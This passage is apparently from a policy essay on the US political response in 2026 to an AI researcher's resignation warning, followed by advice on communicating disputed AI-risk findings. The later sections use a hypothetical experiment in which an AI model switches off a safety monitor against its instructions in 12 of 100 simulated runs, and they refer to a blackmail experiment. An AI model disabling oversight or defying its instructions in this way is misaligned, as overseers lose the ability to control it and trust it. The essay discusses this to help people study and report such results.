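Another explanation, from conservative critics, was that safety campaigners had staged the event. The Wall Street Journal published an interview about 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three prominent advocates shared the post within 15 minutes. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz gave Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022. Coxon denied working with any third party. According to the Journal's profile of him, he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety,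 who quickly spread his statements.

He clearly planned the publicity, as most people who leave a job to make a point would, so the first day's attention is a poor measure of spontaneous public concern. The planning does not make the warning false, and a few well-connected advocates can hardly account for 169 million views.

The warning also put some people off. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same legislator still supported a special committee on AI, one of the measures the warning had helped to promote, because its members could learn the subject so that everyone else's staff wouldn't have to.

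One resignation is not enough to show which of these conditions was necessary. The episode is also hard to assign to the expert route or the public route, because Coxon was a specialist but legislators heard him when everyone else did. According to Amuse on X, a senator cited his posts within 15 hours and a governor within 16. No poll could have measured voters' reaction by then, so the first officials to respond relied on the posts or on a guess about how voters would feel. Later polls did not show a clear rise in concern about the pace of AI.

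### What stopped a law?

Trump opposed new rules from the start. He called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said that existing powers over the companies were enough, which, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), suggested he would not sign a bill. Legislators who expect a veto have less reason to make difficult compromises. But no bill reached Trump in September, so other obstacles were enough to stop legislation that month.

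Time was one obstacle to a law, as the House had four working days left before the election. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a group of Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep members in Washington until they had agreed on safeguards, but he refused. Everett and Gold (2026) concluded in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September, eight days after the resignation, there was almost no chance of a law before the election. Congress has acted quickly in other emergencies, such as the 2008 financial crisis, but in that case the president wanted a law.

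Johnson argued that emergency regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China". That argument is strongest against a moratorium that only American companies would obey, and weaker against testing or incident reports, which need not slow a company much. Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without losing ground. Senator Chris Van Hollen, by contrast, responded to the rivalry by calling for urgent talks with China on safety.

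Johnson also said that Congress was less qualified to write rules than the people developing the technology, and that the companies could police themselves. This resembles the deference to industry that Culpepper found in quiet politics, although AI was no longer a quiet issue. But Johnson deferred selectively, since he also said that fears within the industry that AI could wipe out humanity were overstated.

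Legislators who wanted a law disagreed about whether it should override state laws. The Senate draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the risks it covered, and the FRONTIER Act would have done something similar for three years. Companies wanted one set of national rules. Cantwell opposed giving up state laws for a weak federal standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

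The people most worried about AI therefore did not all support the bill with the best chance of passing. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the Senate talks, while Anthropic, many Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Disagreements had resurfaced by 11 September (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that their committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

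Responsibility for AI is split among many committees, including those on commerce, security and energy. A special committee might have brought the work together, but it would have taken some power from the heads of existing committees. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense". Democrats had the same problem after they won the election, when some of their incoming chairs lobbied against a special committee in the House.

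The effect of campaign money is harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal reported that industry groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on the elections, mostly in races that were already one-sided, and that they sometimes cancelled each other out. The spending probably changed few results, but it could still have made legislators cautious, since even a member in a safe seat may not want a rich opponent. The companies also lobbied in private, where some warned against rules they considered too burdensome.

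Safety groups also have wealthy backers. Amuse on X lists grants that a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn recommended in 2025, including $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Staff of both groups were among the first to share Coxon's post. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. These grants are much smaller than the industry's election spending, but they give some of the groups asking for regulation a financial connection to a company it would affect.

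### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled, Trump signed an accord with six chief executives: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord left room for future regulation but relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump called this approach "self-policing".

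The signatories disagreed about the danger. Amodei had largely endorsed Coxon's warning, while Huang had called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. As at Bletchley, people with opposing views could sign because the text required little that any of them opposed. The accord committed companies to more than a speech would have, but they could ignore it without breaking the law. As a policy response, it is closer to a public statement than to an adopted rule.

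The accord fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, but three weeks of alarm was too short to test what he expects to happen when public attention lasts.

### The election and its aftermath

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appeared to have given legislators a mandate on AI. They based this on the exit poll that combined AI with data centres.

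Legislators began preparing for January. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions. Lori Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

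AI also became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Hickenlooper (2026), a senator from Colorado, wrote to both candidates asking for a "day-one plan" that included outside evaluations, and suggested that they consider banning recursive self-improvement. He told them that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election. His letter discussed jobs, energy bills and water before experts' warnings of catastrophe, so he was evidently thinking about both voters and specialists.

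Van Hollen replied that he would pursue basic safety legislation in his first 100 days, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. He lost to Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had been the favourite throughout and the ballot was secret, so the result is weak evidence of how senators view AI.

A week before that vote, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that nobody could safely release their most powerful models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting* (Mills, 2026) quotes four senators who demanded action, all Democrats or their allies. Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until the following year.

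These reports involved many more insiders than Coxon's resignation did, yet the senators Mills quotes responded only with statements. The sources were anonymous and made no public sacrifice. The timing also differed, though, because the Democrats had won but would not control Congress until January, so the comparison is weak evidence that a named person who makes a sacrifice is more persuasive.

By 4 December, according to the Associated Press, legislators had still not agreed on what a law should include, whether it should override state laws, or whether to create a special committee. The Democrats' election win had not removed the main obstacles to passing a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Overturning a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans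 if everyone voted and no Democrat defected.

One analyst suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats could match their proposals to a framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. A law on those subjects might pass more easily, but it could leave out the dangers that Coxon and Amodei had described.

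### Faster action elsewhere

California had adopted two AI safety laws by 10 September. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. The other requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029. Both partly restore the outside scrutiny that legislators had removed from SB 53 the year before. Neither requires developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have.

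Governor Newsom announced that he had signed the laws the day after Coxon resigned, but the legislature had already passed them, so Coxon's warning cannot explain what they contain. California had been arguing about audits since 2024 and had a bill ready, while Congress was still negotiating an unpublished text. Other states were slower. In Utah, Fiefia withdrew his safety bill earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it.

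Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer, has faced accusations of helping restricted chips reach China.

Eighteen days after the first report, the Commerce Department issued a binding interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting computing power on restricted chips abroad. During those weeks it also added Megaspeed to a list of companies that face trade restrictions. The scandal may have hastened these measures, although the smuggling accusations were older. The department could act without waiting for Congress because it already had power over exports.

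### How far did the response get?

The federal response on safety reached the third step. Hearings, briefings and letters showed that Congress was paying attention, dozens of members made public statements, and several introduced bills. Hawley's investigation could compel answers, but a Senate subcommittee cannot fine a company or halt a model, and there was no new federal safety law to enforce. California reached the fourth step, with duties that begin in 2028 and 2029.

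Some of the activity in Congress had little to do with AI safety, mainly because much of the concern about AI was about data centres. In September Johnson planned a vote on a bill about data centres but declined to schedule one on the risks of AI models, which suggests that he thought anger over electricity bills was a greater electoral danger than fear of extinction. A candidate's promise to "deal with AI" during the campaign could have referred to data centres or to the risks of the models.

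The Nvidia scandal made it even harder to interpret what happened after October. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Huang's conduct as a reason for Congress to regulate, so anger about a spying case became an argument for rules on technology companies generally. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists investigations that legislators have promised for 2027. Recent entries include chip exports, surveillance and Google's treatment of schools. Nationwide technology outages in November added to the pressure. Schumer asked the administration to investigate them, and Van Hollen's plan cited recent cyber disruptions, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026).

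Lobbying by AI companies also makes it harder to tell what influenced policymakers. OpenAI, the largest developer, had asked for federal rules in June, before the attack, and it contacted congressional offices again on 9 September. If Congress passes something close to OpenAI's proposals in 2027, the law could reflect the attack, Coxon's warning, voters' anger or OpenAI's lobbying.

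## How should researchers report an alarming result that is still disputed?

Researchers can say how uncertain a number is without losing much trust, so they have little to gain from hiding the uncertainty. Readers react worse when told that experts disagree, but experts do disagree about most AI risk findings, and leaving that out would mislead people. Nearly all the evidence on readers' reactions comes from members of the public reading about subjects such as unemployment and vaccines, so ministers reading about AI may react differently.

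### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read that the UK had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across all the topics in that experiment, trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague statement.

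Psychologists compare such results using *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. In four online experiments, giving a range with a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in its source by 0.03, which is close to zero. Vague wording lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. A *d* of 0.15 means that about 56% of the people who saw no range trusted the number more than the average person who saw one.

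In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% did not detectably reduce their trust in the figure or the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. However, most of those studies used invented communicators, so readers had little at stake in deciding whether to trust them.

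AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* uses the unemployment experiments to recommend numerical ranges, and notes that people should be less confident in an uncertain number. But doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain participants thought the number was. Brazilian officials and development bank staff also paid too little attention to how precise estimates were, so a range alone may not show a minister how weak the evidence is.

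### Disagreement among experts

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and separated uncertainty about a quantity from disagreement among experts. Reports of disagreement never had a positive overall effect, and in 17 of the 48 publications they had a negative one. In several of these, the only effect was that readers thought the scientists were less certain, as they should after reading an accurate report of a dispute. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that reporting disagreement had a small average effect of −0.12.

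Gustafson and Rice report that giving ranges and probabilities has only positive or null effects. This is slightly too favorable, since their own table includes a study in which a range raised trust but lowered ratings of the source's expertise.

Readers' existing views also matter. In one experiment in the review, news that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. A disputed AI result could likewise make a worried legislator more worried and a sceptical one more sceptical. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, hypothesised that people react worst to caveats on evidence they already agree with. If so, readers who already worry about AI may react worst to caveats on an alarming result.

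It may help if researchers and their critics can agree on what they don't know. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes research on a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Readers trusted the source less when experts were evenly split on whether the link existed than when all of them agreed that it was uncertain. After an AI experiment, the researchers and their critics could try to write one sentence together about what it leaves open. If they can't, the researchers should still report the dispute.

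### Consensus messages and frightening messages

When experts do agree, telling people so mainly changes how much agreement they think there is. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 online volunteers. Before the experiment gave them the true figure, participants guessed, on average, that about 85% of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. Reading that the figure is 97% corrected much of this error (*d* = 0.47). It barely changed participants' own beliefs about climate change (*d* = 0.06 to 0.10) or their worry (*d* = 0.05, with a confidence interval that includes zero), and it did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

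AI researchers have no consensus figure comparable to the 97% agreement among climate scientists on human-caused warming. They can accurately say that most of those surveyed want more safety research, but they should not present a median estimate of extinction risk as a consensus.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an average *d* of 0.29. The effect was stronger when the messages included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help, but it did not reverse without one. The messages also worked better when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, than for a new habit.

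Other reviewers are less confident. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that fear can also make people avoid or resist a message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. That study found no difference between a frightening message and an ordinary one.

An honest efficacy statement about AI is hard to write for the general public, since most readers can do little about a dangerous model. An official can fund a second test or question the company, and either would be a single action. This is a reason to suggest a next step in a briefing, although none of these experiments tested this on officials. Van der Bles and colleagues recruited online participants and BBC readers, the climate study used volunteers, and Gustafson and Rice's sample categories do not include officials.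 Tannenbaum and colleagues compared audiences by sex, culture and readiness to change, but not by whether they held office.

### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a vocabulary for alarming claims that rest on uneven evidence. Its authors rate their confidence in a claim separately from the likelihood of the outcome. They rate confidence from very low to very high, based on whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. For likelihood, they use terms tied to probabilities, so "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. They generally give a likelihood only when they have enough confidence to support one.

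Two people can give the same probability with very different confidence. Someone about to toss a fair coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% may have no idea what the chance is.

This system allows scientists to include warnings. The IPCC's 2021 report projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists do not understand ice-sheet collapse well enough. A government planning a flood barrier needs to know both estimates and which one has better support.

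Readers often misunderstand words for probability. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people trusted information less, and used it less in decisions, when a label described the evidence as low or uncertain in quality. Labeling the evidence high quality made no significant difference compared with no label. Readers apparently assume that evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise, so they are likely to trust a weak study too much if the researcher doesn't label it.

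### Twelve runs out of a hundred

Suppose researchers put a model in charge of orders in a simulated office. A monitoring program blocks an urgent order, and the model's instructions forbid it to switch the monitor off. The researchers deliberately leave it no permitted way to meet the deadline. In 12 of 100 runs, the model switches the monitor off. In another 100 runs, the monitor doesn't block the order, and the model never switches it off.

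If *p* is the observed rate (0.12), *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, Wilson's formula gives the 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval is about 7% to 20%, which allows only for chance differences between runs of one scenario. If the researchers had instead run ten wordings ten times each, runs with the same wording might have tended to give similar results. With a correlation of 0.3 between those runs, the formula used earlier for experts who share their errors shows that the 100 runs would give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The interval would then widen to about 4% to 29%.

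Neither interval gives a rate for real offices. At a hypothetical 100 million tasks a day, a 12% rate would mean 12 incidents a day if one task in a million resembled the scenario, and 12,000 if one in a thousand did. The researchers don't know which frequency is closer to the truth, so they should not offer a figure for ordinary use.

In the abstract of their paper, they could write:

> We tested whether an AI model would switch off a monitor that stopped it from finishing a task. In a simulated office, we forbade the model to switch off the monitor and left it no permitted way to meet its deadline. It switched the monitor off in 12 of 100 runs (95% interval 7% to 20%), and in none of 100 runs in which the monitor did not interfere. We cannot estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. If the behaviour disappears when others reword the scenario, our wording probably caused it.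 The concern is more serious if the behaviour persists when the model has a permitted way to finish.

A legislator needs the same claim, with less method and something to do about it:

> In a simulated office, an AI model switched off a safety monitor against its instructions in 12 of 100 test runs. The researchers had left the model no permitted way to finish its job. The true rate for this test is probably between 7% and 20%, but nobody knows the rate in real use. Outside researchers have not repeated the test. The finding would deserve less weight if the behaviour disappeared when they reworded the test, and more if it persisted when the model had a permitted way to finish. This result alone does not settle whether to restrict the model. You could ask the developer whether it has seen this behaviour in real use, and ask a government institute to repeat the test.

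The press notice has to survive being cut to its headline:

> **AI model switched off monitor in 12 of 100 runs of a simulated test**
>
> Researchers gave an AI model a simulated office job with no permitted way to finish it. In 12 of 100 runs, the model switched off a monitoring program it had been told to leave alone. The true rate for this test is probably between 7% and 20%, but the test does not show how often this happens in real use. Other scientists have not yet checked the result. If the behaviour disappears when the test is reworded, the test itself probably caused it. If the model still does it when it has a permitted way to finish, there is more reason to worry.

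All three versions give the count because people in Vivalt and Coville's study judged precision better from a sample size than from an interval. The headline includes the word "simulated" because headlines about the blackmail experiment left out the scenario. The experiment did not test whether the model wanted to escape oversight, so none of the versions includes that claim.

Legislators will probably retell the result in one sentence, as they did with the blackmail story, so the researcher may as well write that sentence. It could read, "The model switched off a monitor in 12 of 100 runs of a simulation that left it no permitted option."

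### Should a warning start with extinction?

Researchers who think AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to open with that. Those who favour plain warnings argue that a researcher should give her real reason for concern. If she talks about deepfakes because they are an easier subject, an official may ban deepfakes and consider the problem solved. He may also feel deceived when he learns what she feared. Experiments offer some support for speaking plainly. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms. Many British parliamentarians also signed ControlAI's statement, which mentions extinction.

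Others would start with harms that officials can check. A hacked company can show what happened to it, while informed estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Americans who compared messages about AI found those about extinction the least compelling, and critics such as the AI Now Institute object that talk of extinction distracts governments. Predictions with dates are especially risky. If a researcher says there is a 10% chance of disaster by 2030 and nothing happens, many listeners will conclude that she was wrong, even though her estimate may have been reasonable.

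Which danger to raise first depends partly on the proposed remedy. Outside audits and incident reports could help against both fraud and loss of control, so their supporters can start with either. A ban on superintelligence would make little sense as a response to deepfakes, so people who want one will eventually have to argue about extinction.

This dispute matters more to campaigners than to a researcher with one finding. The office experiment does not show that AI will cause extinction, so she should begin by describing what the model did. If a legislator asks whether she thinks AI could kill everyone, she should answer honestly and explain that her answer rests on wider arguments, which some colleagues reject, and not on the experiment's 12 runs.

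### Officials or a mass movement?

People who prefer to work through officials and advisers argue that a small audience can hear a complicated claim in full and act on it quickly. Governments already deal with some dangers, such as asteroid impacts, with hardly any public demand. A mass movement has to simplify its claims, and its supporters may care most about something else, such as data centres. If one party takes up the cause, the other may come to oppose it.

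Supporters of a public movement reply that experts have been warning officials since 2023, and that the resulting measures were mostly voluntary or modest. Pressure from voters could give a minister a reason to impose rules that companies dislike. The climate movement mobilised large numbers of people over a harm that lay mainly in the future. Avoiding the public also doesn't keep an issue out of party politics. Specialists and officials wrote Biden's executive order with little public involvement, and the Republicans still promised to repeal it.

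Both public campaigning and private advice can damage a researcher's credibility. If she speaks at protests, officials may treat her next result as campaigning. If she advises ministers in private, she may look like a lobbyist, particularly if a wealthy donor pays for her post. Officials can also easily set private advice aside, and a request that sounds impossible, such as a worldwide moratorium, can end the discussion. Protest movements can neglect research needs such as better control groups, because few people will march for them.

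Much of this disagreement is about timing and how drastic the remedy must be. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years may doubt that a movement could grow fast enough. Others may think that only a binding halt would be enough, and doubt that any government would impose one without heavy public pressure. Researchers can also publish and brief officials while campaigners organise, provided that both groups make the same claim. Otherwise, an official who hears a cautious version in her office and a lurid one on television will wonder which one the researcher believes.

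### Before and after publication

Peer review can take many months, and by then the company may have withdrawn the model. Publishing immediately lets mistakes spread before anyone has looked for them. A reasonable compromise is to give a few outsiders, including a known sceptic, two weeks with the draft, and then publish their objections alongside it. Readers also need to be able to check the work themselves, which they could not do with the first nuclear winter paper, despite its private review. AI researchers should therefore release their prompts, transcripts and code with the paper, unless these would help someone cause harm.

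Researchers who publish before peer review should say prominently that their work has not been reviewed. The medical preprint server medRxiv warns readers that its papers have not passed peer review and that news media should not report them as established.

How much advance notice researchers should give depends on how much publication could help someone do harm. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. A similar delay makes sense for a result that could help someone build a biological weapon. The office experiment would help an attacker very little, so a few days would be enough for the developer to check the facts and for officials to prepare a response. The researchers should set the publication date before giving notice, or the people they notify could block publication. They should also tell the opposition when they tell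 the government, because early access can damage trust. In 2017 the UK's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers its figures 24 hours early, after statisticians argued that the practice undermined public confidence.

Some disputed results will turn out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people whose first message had admitted uncertainty. Although this is one study on one subject, it suggests that researchers may lose less trust over a mistaken warning if they included caveats, even ones that seemed to weaken the warning at first.

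A correction should reach the people who heard the original claim. Researchers can keep a list of the offices and reporters they contacted, and send the new result to all of them. Suppose another team tries 20 wordings of the office scenario, and the model switches off the monitor in only 3 of 400 runs. The first team could write:

> In March we told you that an AI model switched off a monitor in 12 of 100 runs of a simulated test that left it no permitted way to finish its task. Another team has since reworded the test in 20 ways and seen this in 3 of 400 runs. We now think our wording caused most of the switch-offs we saw. We ask anyone who has cited our result to cite theirs too.

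A legislator who had quoted the first figure could then read this note into the record.
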